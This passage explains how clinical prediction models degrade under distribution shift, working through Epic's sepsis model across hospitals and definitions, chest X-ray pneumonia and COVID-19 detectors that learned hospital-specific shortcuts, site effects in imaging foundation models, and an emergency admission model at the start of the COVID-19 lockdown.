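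Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained figures for each hospital, with AUROCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. At the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. At the hospital with the least sepsis, 4%, it was 0.72. Among the other six, the sepsis rate did not predict performance well. One hospital with a rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70, while another with a rate of 6.5% had 0.60. The link between sepsis rates and performance therefore depends largely on the two hospitals with rates near 12%.

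Patel and colleagues pooled these nine results with two from Michigan and got an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). All eleven results were below Epic's range. Heterogeneity was 99.7%, which means that chance explains almost none of the variation between the results. But most sites had tens of thousands of patients, which makes chance differences tiny, so this percentage would be high even if the sites differed only modestly. The range from 0.54 to 0.72 gives a hospital a better idea of what to expect.

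The pooled figure also represents fewer places than it seems to, because both Michigan studies used the same medical centre at overlapping dates and the other nine hospitals belong to one network. The values also depend heavily on how a study defines sepsis. Other researchers have found higher values for the first version, including 0.83 in a study that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes.

### Patients, definitions and doctors' orders

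Epic's figures and Michigan's came from different patients and used different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognize and bill for, but clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan researchers instead used criteria close to those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans.

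A new definition of sepsis causes a concept shift because it changes the outcome y, and therefore P(y | x), even if the patients and their records stay the same.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) measured how much the definition of sepsis matters by checking the same model scores against three definitions. They ran the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States. The model scored patients in 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024, and staff did not see the scores.

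Sepsis-3, the usual definition in research, requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection, identified in the record by a culture order and antibiotics. SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge hospitals, requires organ failure and at least two signs of inflammation. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event requires organ failure and a sustained course of antibiotics, so it excludes patients whose doctors soon stopped the antibiotics.

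| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Changing only the definition of sepsis changed the AUROC by 0.09. Epic trained the second version to predict Sepsis-3, yet its AUROC was highest under SEP-1. The definitions rank differently on precision-recall, partly because Sepsis-3 includes more than twice as many cases as SEP-1. The model can therefore look better or worse depending on the definition and measure chosen. The definition could also explain part of the gap between Epic's and Michigan's results, but the 2021 study did not test the model on Epic's definition, so the size of its effect is unknown.

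The third problem is that the first version used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 12:15 the model processes the new order and its score rises above the threshold. At 2:00 a blood test shows that the kidneys are failing, and the patient meets the definition of sepsis. The alert counts as a warning an hour and 45 minutes before onset, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis and had triggered the alert by ordering antibiotics.

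Kamran and colleagues showed in 2024 how much scores produced after treatment began can inflate a model's measured accuracy. As Dutta and colleagues recount, the first version had an AUROC of 0.62 at Michigan, but only 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, on predictions made before treatment began. Late scores also help to explain the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's. According to the University of Michigan, the 2021 researchers removed the scores of patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had intervened, and this, together with the new definition, lowered the AUROC from Epic's range to 0.63. Hospitals also differ in how soon doctors order antibiotics and for which patients, so a model that relies on these orders is vulnerable to differences in practice when it moves to a new hospital, as is one that relies on calcium tests.

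The second version still uses the medicines patients have received as inputs, but it seems to depend less on doctors acting first. When Wong and colleagues (2026) moved the onset of sepsis back to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each of four health systems.

The evidence from Mass General Brigham is less clear. Leaving out predictions made after the first culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3, and Dutta and colleagues conclude there was no significant loss. But when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, while the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. If the model's predictions had merely reflected doctors' existing suspicions, both measures should have fallen.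 More likely, the restriction left a sicker group in which sepsis was more common and patients with sepsis were harder to distinguish from those without it.

### One threshold at four health systems

For the second version, Epic replaced the logistic regression with a series of decision trees, and it lets each hospital fit the model to its own records. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. They defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria at all four sites. To compare the sites fairly, they chose the score threshold at each one that flagged 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

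| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that flags 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Out of 1,000 encounters at Michigan, 41 involve sepsis. The model flags about 25 of them and raises about 163 false alarms. Out of 1,000 encounters at MetroHealth, 18 involve sepsis, and the model flags about 11 of them and raises about 39 false alarms. Michigan's staff would have to review nearly four times as many alerts as MetroHealth's to catch a little over twice as many cases.

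The scores in the middle row are a bigger problem for anyone who wants a standard setting. If all four systems used Michigan's 14, the other three would catch more than 60% of their cases but would also have more false alarms than the table implies. If all four used Emory's 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60%. The study doesn't report how many fewer, but an invented example shows why. Ten sepsis patients at one hospital have highest scores of 4, 6, 9, 12, 14, 18, 22, 30, 41 and 60, so a threshold of 14 catches six of them and a threshold of 37 catches two. Ten patients at another hospital have highest scores of 12, 20, 28, 33, 37, 45, 52, 61, 70 and 82, so a threshold of 37 catches six and 14 catches nine.

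A likely reason Michigan needed such a low threshold is that the model separated its patients least well. When a model separates patients poorly, it gives most of them a middling score, so those who go on to develop sepsis don't stand out. Prevalence doesn't explain the low threshold, because Michigan had the second-highest sepsis rate and a higher rate should push scores up. The score isn't a probability in any case, since a score of 60 at Mass General Brigham did not mean a 60% risk.

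Even within one hospital network, the same threshold can give very different results for younger and older patients. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine near Boston. They used a threshold of 25, the score Epic recommends for a first evaluation. At this threshold, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and 67% in patients over 69. Among patients without sepsis, it raised false alarms for fewer than 1 in 100 of the younger group and almost a third of the older group. A hospital that used the same threshold but served much younger patients could expect fewer alerts and more missed cases, even if the model performed exactly as it did at Tufts within each age group.

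The 60% in the table also leaves out some sepsis cases. Epic advises disregarding the score in the first hour of a visit unless the result of a complete blood count, a routine blood test, is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count result. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30% at Michigan. If the alert catches 60% of the remaining cases at each hospital, it catches about 54% of all sepsis cases at Emory and about 42% at Michigan. The delay before a blood count depends on staffing, crowding and the laboratory, so a slow laboratory can make a sepsis model less useful without changing its AUROC.

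### What local fitting leaves unknown

All four health systems had fitted the second version to their own past patients before they switched it on. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how the model performs without this step. Their results show how well Epic's method works when a hospital retrains the model, not how well a finished model works when moved to a new hospital unchanged. The alerts were also live during the study, and may have prompted some of the culture and antibiotic orders that count towards Sepsis-3.

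The Tufts study partly fills the gap, because Tuttle and colleagues used the version that Epic supplies before any local fitting, and staff did not see its scores. Over 31,951 hospital visits, 3.3% of which involved sepsis, the AUROC was 0.86, within the range of the four fitted models. At the threshold of 25, the model caught 62% of cases, with a positive predictive value of 14.5%. Emory had almost the same sepsis rate and caught a similar share of its cases, but one in four of its alerts was correct, against one in seven at Tufts. Local fitting may be the reason, or sepsis may be easier to distinguish in Emory's patients. Neither study tested both versions on the same patients, which would settle the question.

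Tuttle and colleagues also question whether an AUROC of 0.86 reflects what staff experience. Researchers usually calculate AUROC from one score per patient. At Tufts, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole visit for everyone else. This leaves out false alarms that occurred days before a patient developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of under five hours, so they had little time to set off false alarms.

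For each hour of a visit, the researchers took the patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The researchers also simulated a common remedy, silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, which meant that an early false alert could silence a later true one. With this change, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

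At Mass General Brigham, which had fitted the model locally, the AUROC for predictions over an eight-hour horizon was 0.84. The gap is large, but Tuttle and colleagues averaged their results over separate hours of the stay, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The Tufts paper is also a preprint from a single network. Its results are encouraging for how the unfitted model ranks whole visits but discouraging for individual alerts.

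Local fitting is harder for small hospitals. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters, according to Patel and colleagues, and Mass General Brigham used about 250,000. Its two smallest hospitals together had 11,215 encounters in five and a half months. A single hospital with half that volume would need almost three years to reach 35,000, and its practices could change in the meantime.

### Harder patients or a worse model

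The AUROC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham includes everyone who came to the emergency department, and in 68% of all encounters the patient went home from there. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Both calculations used the same model, hospitals and definition of sepsis.

The AUROC depends on which patients are included, because it compares the scores of patients with sepsis against those of patients without it. About 70% of the people without sepsis had gone home from the emergency department, so about 70% of the pairs matched a patient with sepsis against one of them. These pairs are easy to rank because many people who go home have something minor, such as a sprained ankle or a rash. For example, if patients with sepsis outscore 95% of the people who went home and 75% of everyone else, the AUROC would be 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.89. Excluding the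 people who went home would lower it to 0.75 without changing any patient's score.

The AUROC also falls as patients get sicker. For predictions over eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues point out that almost everyone on a ward, and even more so in intensive care, has abnormal readings and a raised risk. At Tufts the AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69.

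This casts doubt on the ranking of the four health systems in the table above. The median stay was 0.2 days at MetroHealth, which had the highest AUROC, and 0.9 days at Michigan, which had the lowest, so MetroHealth's AUROC probably reflects far more people with minor complaints. Wong and colleagues also note that more of the sepsis at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, and that earlier research found sepsis harder to predict when it develops later in a hospital stay. The model may have worked equally well for similar patients in Cleveland and Ann Arbor, but the published results do not allow that comparison.

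A low AUROC at a new hospital reflects a weakness in the model only if another model could rank the same patients better. The Los Angeles admission model clearly failed this test in Boston, where it scored 0.62 and a local model scored 0.90. The best comparison for Epic's first version comes from the four health systems, where it kept running in the background after the second version took over the alerts. On the same encounters, the first version had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and the second between 0.82 and 0.92, and the second was better at every site. The first version had therefore missed something that a model could learn from the patients' records. The improvement might have come from the second version's design, its training on Sepsis-3 or local fitting, and the study can't separate the three.

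No such comparison exists for the original Michigan result, but the Mass General Brigham figures allow a rough one. The 2021 study included only admitted patients. For patients admitted from the emergency department at Mass General Brigham, the second version had an AUROC of 0.84 under SEP-1, 0.75 under Sepsis-3 and 0.69 under the Adult Sepsis Event. Michigan's 0.63 is below all of these. Patients whose sepsis is harder to predict, a stricter definition and the removal of late scores could well explain much, but probably not all, of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. The hospitals differ, so this is only a plausibility check.

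Nobody knows why the model performed poorly at the two hospitals in the nine-hospital study with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56, because no second model's results on those patients have been published. The problem could be the model, or sepsis could be harder to predict in those patients. The alerts are of little use to nurses either way, but the cause matters to the hospitals' managers because retraining will help only if the problem is the model. Otherwise, they might do better to use the alert only in the emergency department, where it works best. Lyons and colleagues similarly suggested that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

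### Sepsis Watch and Epic's reply

Duke Health, an academic health system in North Carolina, developed Sepsis Watch. When Valan and colleagues tested it at four sites of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio, its AUROC stayed above 0.9. This is strong evidence that a sepsis model can rank patients well at new hospitals despite differences in local practice. But community hospitals may well have more patients who are easy to rank than academic centres do, as the results from Mass General Brigham suggest. The area under the precision-recall curve was at best about the same as the 0.24 of Epic's second version under Sepsis-3, so the higher AUROC doesn't necessarily mean fewer false alarms. To rank the two products, both would have to be tested on the same patients.

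Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the 2021 study. According to the news site Fierce Healthcare, Epic also responded to the complaint that its model was secret, saying that hospital administrators could see the formula and the inputs and that customers had access to data on the model's accuracy.

Epic had a fair point about accuracy. Singh himself said that the company "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. But a hospital buys an alert to find patients whose sepsis its doctors have not yet recognized, and the Michigan definition was more useful for that purpose. Epic's answer about secrecy is weaker. Access for customers helps a hospital that has the staff to run its own tests, but it leaves out independent researchers and patients. Epic's descriptions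 of its models, which Patel and colleagues cite, are still open only to people whose institution has access.

The second version addresses much of the criticism. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and hospitals can fit it to their own patients. In Epic's own tests at three sites, it had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. This time, most of the outside results for whole visits matched or exceeded the company's range, with Michigan just below it at 0.82. But in August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

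## A pneumonia detector that learned to recognise the hospital

Chest X-rays contain traces of the hospital where they were taken, just as records of test orders reflect clinicians' habits. These traces are present even though pneumonia usually appears as a pale patch in the lung at any hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a neural network can use them to raise its test score without getting better at finding pneumonia.

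The researchers collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Average age of patients | 47 | 63 | 50 |
| X-rays labelled as pneumonia | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |

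Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed, because Mount Sinai used a program that read radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. So the gap between 34% and 1% partly reflects sicker patients and partly a looser definition, as with sepsis.

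The researchers used a convolutional network, a type of neural network that builds up from small patches of pixels to larger patterns. They trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept each patient's images from these two hospitals on the same side of the split between training and test data. The AUROCs for pneumonia were:

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
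|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The AUCs of the two single-hospital networks fell by 0.055 and 0.085 when each was tested at the other's hospital, far less than the Los Angeles admission model's fell in Boston. Neither network did significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the study could have missed a real drop there.

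The bottom row is stranger because the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled test images, but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images that made up the pool.

### Why pooling rewards a network for recognizing the hospital

In a pooled test set, many of the pairs that AUROC compares consist of a case from the hospital with a lot of pneumonia and a non-case from the hospital with very little. A model ranks all of those pairs correctly if it scores every image from the first hospital higher than every image from the second.

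Suppose hospital A has 10 X-rays, 4 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B has 25, only 1 of them with pneumonia. A model ignores the lungs and gives every X-ray from A a risk of 40% and every X-ray from B a risk of 4%. Together the hospitals have 5 cases and 30 non-cases, which makes 150 pairs:

| Case from | Non-case from | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 4 × 24 = 96 | right | 96 |
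| B | A | 1 × 6 = 6 | wrong | 0 |
| A | A | 4 × 6 = 24 | tie | 12 |
| B | B | 1 × 24 = 24 | tie | 12 |

A tie earns half a point, so the AUROC is 120/150, or 0.80. The model is also perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the X-rays from A and 4% of those from B show pneumonia. But within either hospital every X-ray has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the model can't help a doctor decide which patient to treat.

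Zech and colleagues made the same calculation with their own data. A model that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. The network that used the images scored only 0.07 higher.

Training pushes a network towards this solution. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce log loss, the penalty for inaccurate predicted risks. A network that has learned nothing yet can do no better than predict the overall pneumonia rate for every image, which was about 10% across NIH and Mount Sinai. If some weights begin to respond to a mark found only on Mount Sinai images, the network can raise its prediction to 34% for those images and lower it to 1% for the rest. With the numbers of images in this study, that change alone would cut the log loss by about a third. Log loss does not distinguish between improvements that come from detecting pneumonia and those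 that come from detecting the mark. The mark is probably easier to learn, because it looks much the same on every image from the hospital, while pneumonia varies from patient to patient and can be faint.

The network also learns what pneumonia looks like, so it can combine signs of the disease with the identity of the hospital. The result resembles the odds correction for prevalence shift, with a different constant for each hospital. A network that fully used the difference in rates would give the same lung shadow about 40 times higher odds of pneumonia at Mount Sinai than at NIH. Like the prevalence correction, this adjustment keeps the patients within each hospital in the same order. That explains why the pooled network ranked them about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's data, even though its score on the pooled data was much higher.

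The adjustment is correct for images from those two hospitals. But a third hospital has its own pneumonia rate, and the network has no adjustment for it. If some of the new hospital's images resemble Mount Sinai's, perhaps because they come from a portable machine, their scores will rise whether or not the patients have pneumonia.

The researchers set thresholds that caught about 95% of pneumonia cases in each test set. At those thresholds, the network trained on both hospitals had a specificity of 71% on the pooled images, but 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% at both NIH and Indiana. In Indiana, it flagged 38 of the 39 patients with pneumonia, along with about 2,900 of the 3,768 X-rays without it. A buyer who had seen only the pooled result would have expected fewer than 1,200 false alarms.

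### How a network can tell where an X-ray was taken

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify where each X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images.

One obvious clue was the small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, because the tokens differ between hospitals. But cropping them out would not have hidden which hospital an image came from. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, on average 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the cause is subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

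The same problem can arise inside one hospital. A network distinguished X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the image archive stored the emergency department's X-rays with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked at the images by hand. Among patients with portable X-rays, 41% of those on the wards had pneumonia, compared with 33% in the emergency department, so even a model built for Mount Sinai alone could predict pneumonia better by learning which machine took the image.

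A network can recognize a hospital without using that information to detect pneumonia. To test whether a detector would use it, the researchers varied how much knowing the hospital helped predict pneumonia. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing the share of cases that came from each hospital. They then trained a new network on each group.

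| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC on pooled test images | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, recognizing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled images. The network scored higher on the pooled images as the gap between the rates widened, regardless of which hospital had the higher rate. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

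The evidence that the networks trained on unequal rates got worse in Indiana is weaker. All four scored lower there than the balanced network, but all the Indiana scores depend on the same 39 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest score (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the interval for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819).

The full pooled network had an AUROC of 0.815 in Indiana, higher than either single-hospital network and the balanced one, even though Mount Sinai's real pneumonia rate was nearly 30 times NIH's. This also complicates the usual lesson of the study, that mixing hospitals is dangerous. The pooled network had learned from far more images than the networks in the experiment, which may have made up for any harm from the hospital cue. An Indiana hospital choosing only among these networks would have had good reason to pick the pooled one, but would have been wrong to expect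 an AUROC of 0.931.

### COVID-19 detectors and the marks around the lungs

In 2020 many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on a more extreme version of the same mixture. They took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another, so a model that recognized the source could reach a perfect AUROC. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) rebuilt such detectors to find out what they had learned.

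The first dataset combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, many cut from figures in medical journals, with 112,120 images from NIH. A network trained on it had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources. On images from Valencia in Spain, its AUROC was 0.76, about half as far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A network trained on the Valencia dataset had an AUROC of 0.995 on new images from that dataset and 0.70 on images from the first. The positive and negative images in the Valencia dataset came from the same region, but from separate collections and different periods.

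The researchers tested other explanations before attributing the drop to the data sources. Simpler networks had the same problem. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image, so a difference in how the disease was defined is an unlikely cause.

They then searched for the cues in three ways. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the left and right markers, the corners or the edges. Next, the researchers trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. It changed the lungs, but also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* quotes DeGrave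 as saying that these altered images typically fooled the original detectors.

The most direct test was to edit the X-rays by hand. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 of their original value for the positive one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects, so the detector was responding specifically to the markers and shoulders.

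Some misleading cues can still work in an external test because they appear in both datasets. In both, men made up a larger share of the COVID-19 patients, and networks could predict a patient's sex from the X-rays. Positives and negatives also differed in the same way in where the patient was positioned in the frame. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detector's performance came from real signs of disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining 0.76 depended on cues like these.

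Zech and colleagues described a cue that might predict a diagnosis at every hospital and still be clinically useless. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Such a network could do well in tests at many hospitals but miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who doesn't have a tube yet.

Cropping the images to remove the markers did not improve results on outside data, probably because many other cues remained. Results did improve when DeGrave and colleagues trained another network on positive and negative X-rays from the same Spanish hospitals and the same period. They used about a twentieth as many images as for the earlier Spanish network, but the new network's AUROC on the American and journal images was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the earlier one. They recommend that every hospital in a study contribute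 patients both with and without the disease.

Detectors built from more carefully collected images could transfer well. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes one with an AUROC of 0.82 on later patients from its own health system and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets. With one fixed threshold, it caught between 45% and 52% of cases on all four test sets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined the same three outside datasets and found no telltale differences in sharpness or contrast between positive and negative images, but it did find them in COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled by computer scientists. The steady 0.82 was a more realistic estimate of performance at a new hospital than 0.99.

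### Recent networks and foundation models

Networks trained on a single hospital's X-rays can also rank patients well elsewhere. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH images and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. For the convolutional network, the average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the eight findings that Stanford also labelled. On the ten findings they could compare in Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because the labels were cleaner, not because the network read X-rays better there. Five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while a program had extracted NIH's from radiology reports. Labelling errors can lower the measured AUROC even when a network ranks patients correctly.

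The alert thresholds transferred badly. At the threshold chosen at NIH, the convolutional network flagged 42% of the NIH patients with fluid in the lungs but only 1 of the 121 at Stanford, although its AUROC for ranking the Stanford patients was still above 0.82. A change in prevalence alone would not have changed the sensitivity, so the images or the labels must also have differed. For example, the beam passed from front to back in most of the Stanford X-rays with a recorded view, but in only 38% at NIH.

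Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps could warn a doctor about individual errors. Adding information from the maps to a network's confidence improved error detection by at most 0.011 in AUROC, and in Hanoi it made one network's error detection worse. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect a heatmap beside each X-ray to reveal when the network has made a mistake. This doesn't undermine the COVID-19 audit, which used maps to suggest cues across many images and then checked those cues by editing the images.

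Foundation models for imaging turn each scan into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that a smaller model can use for a particular task. Training on more data has not removed the traces of a scan's source from these embeddings. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) found that, in two such models for functional brain scans, differences between data sources could dominate the clinically relevant signals. According to *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025), developers of foundation models often use the large public X-ray collections, so traces of a few hospitals may end up in many later products.

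It is harder to say how much harm this does. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the site of a brain scan can be read from a network's output even before the network has learned anything from scans, because the scanner's effect on the image is enough. Being able to read the site from an embedding is therefore poor evidence that pretraining taught the model a shortcut. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) similarly warns that it does not show the model relies on the site. Stronger evidence comes from holding the biology fixed and changing only the scanner, or from changing the disease rates as in the pneumonia experiment.

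*Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) attributes the poor transfer of foundation models for brain scans to the way they encode images differently for each dataset. In breast imaging, *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models Across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (2025) found that pretraining on large and diverse data did not guarantee good results on all ten datasets tested. Training on many hospitals gives a model more varied examples, but if disease rates differ between hospitals, recognizing the hospital still improves the model's predictions. For tissue slides, the benchmark in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* removes that advantage by balancing the types of tissue across medical centres. It then measures whether a model's embeddings reflect the biology or the centre.

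Developers can also try to remove the cues. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a pneumonia detector against a second network, which was trained to predict from the detector's output whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. The detector learned to produce output that did not reveal the beam's direction, and its predictions at outside hospitals improved. For a finished foundation model, *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* uses a method that repeatedly trains a simple classifier to identify the site and deletes the part of the embedding that the classifier relied on.

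Such methods can remove too much information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that the scanner or hospital may also be related to how ill the patients are. At Mount Sinai, a portable X-ray often meant that the patient was too unstable to leave the ward. A detector that could no longer recognize portable X-rays would lose a misleading clue about the hospital, but also useful evidence of how ill the patient was.

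## An emergency department in the first weeks of COVID-19

Distribution shift can also affect a model in the hospital that trained it, because patients and working practices change. These changes usually take years, but in March 2020 they took a few weeks. The admission model at Southampton General Hospital is a detailed example from that period.

Duckworth and colleagues used adult visits from 1 April 2019 to 30 April 2020 that ended in admission or discharge. They trained the model on the first 40,309 visits, then tested it on the next 37,367, which came before the United Kingdom went into lockdown on 23 March 2020, and on the 4,726 from that date on. The earlier test set covers the weeks between the country's first registered COVID-19 death and the lockdown, so the "before" results already include some of the disruption.

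The department saw about 218 of these patients a day before the lockdown began and about 121 a day afterwards. There were fewer walk-ins and injuries, so the remaining patients were older and more likely to need admission. Nurses were also recording vital signs more often, partly because Southampton used these measurements to judge the risk of COVID-19.

At first, the record system had no category for the new disease. Staff more often entered a vague complaint such as "unwell adult" and recorded chest pain on breathing or very low blood oxygen in a more specific field, the triage discriminator. Both fields were inputs to the model, and the complaint became less informative just as the discriminator began to include signs of COVID-19.

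### A lower AUROC and a higher average precision

The AUROC fell from 0.856 (95% confidence interval 0.852 to 0.859) before the lockdown to 0.826 (0.814 to 0.837) during it. This drop of 0.03 is small compared with the 0.28 gap between the Los Angeles model and the local one in Boston.

Average precision still rose because the admission rate was higher. To calculate average precision, one ranks patients from the highest score to the lowest, finds the share of admissions among each admitted patient and everyone ranked above them, and averages those shares. Random scores give an average precision roughly equal to the admission rate, so the measure can rise with that rate even if the model ranks patients slightly worse.

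Invented figures for a single threshold show how both things can happen at once:

| | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted patients | 300 | 500 |
| Of these, flagged | 225 (75%) | 375 (75%) |
| Discharged patients | 700 | 500 |
| Of these, flagged | 140 (20%) | 125 (25%) |
| Positive predictive value | 225 of 365 = 62% | 375 of 500 = 75% |

The model in this example mistakenly flags a quarter, instead of a fifth, of the patients who will go home, but there are fewer such patients.

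Duckworth and colleagues also compared the two periods at a sensitivity of 75%, and found that the model flagged a larger share of discharged patients during the pandemic. They conclude that only discharged patients would have received worse predictions, but when sensitivity is the same in both periods, any loss has to appear among those patients. If the researchers had fixed the specificity instead, the same loss would have appeared as missed admissions. A hospital using the model would keep its old threshold, so the mix of false alarms and missed admissions would depend on how the model's scores had changed.

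In the first weeks of March, the weekly AUROC stayed within its margin of error, although the patients and the department's routines had begun to change. A real drop of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily have gone unnoticed, because each week had too few visits for a precise estimate. The margin of error is about ±0.012 for the whole lockdown period, but it would be roughly ±0.027 for a single lockdown week of about 850 visits and near ±0.02 for a normal week of 1,500. Waiting for outcomes added little to the delay in detecting a change, since the hospital knows within hours or days whether it has admitted a patient. The delay came from the small number of visits.

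### What SHAP values measure

To find a signal that might change sooner, Duckworth and colleagues examined how the model made its predictions. They used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) values, which divide a prediction among the model's inputs.

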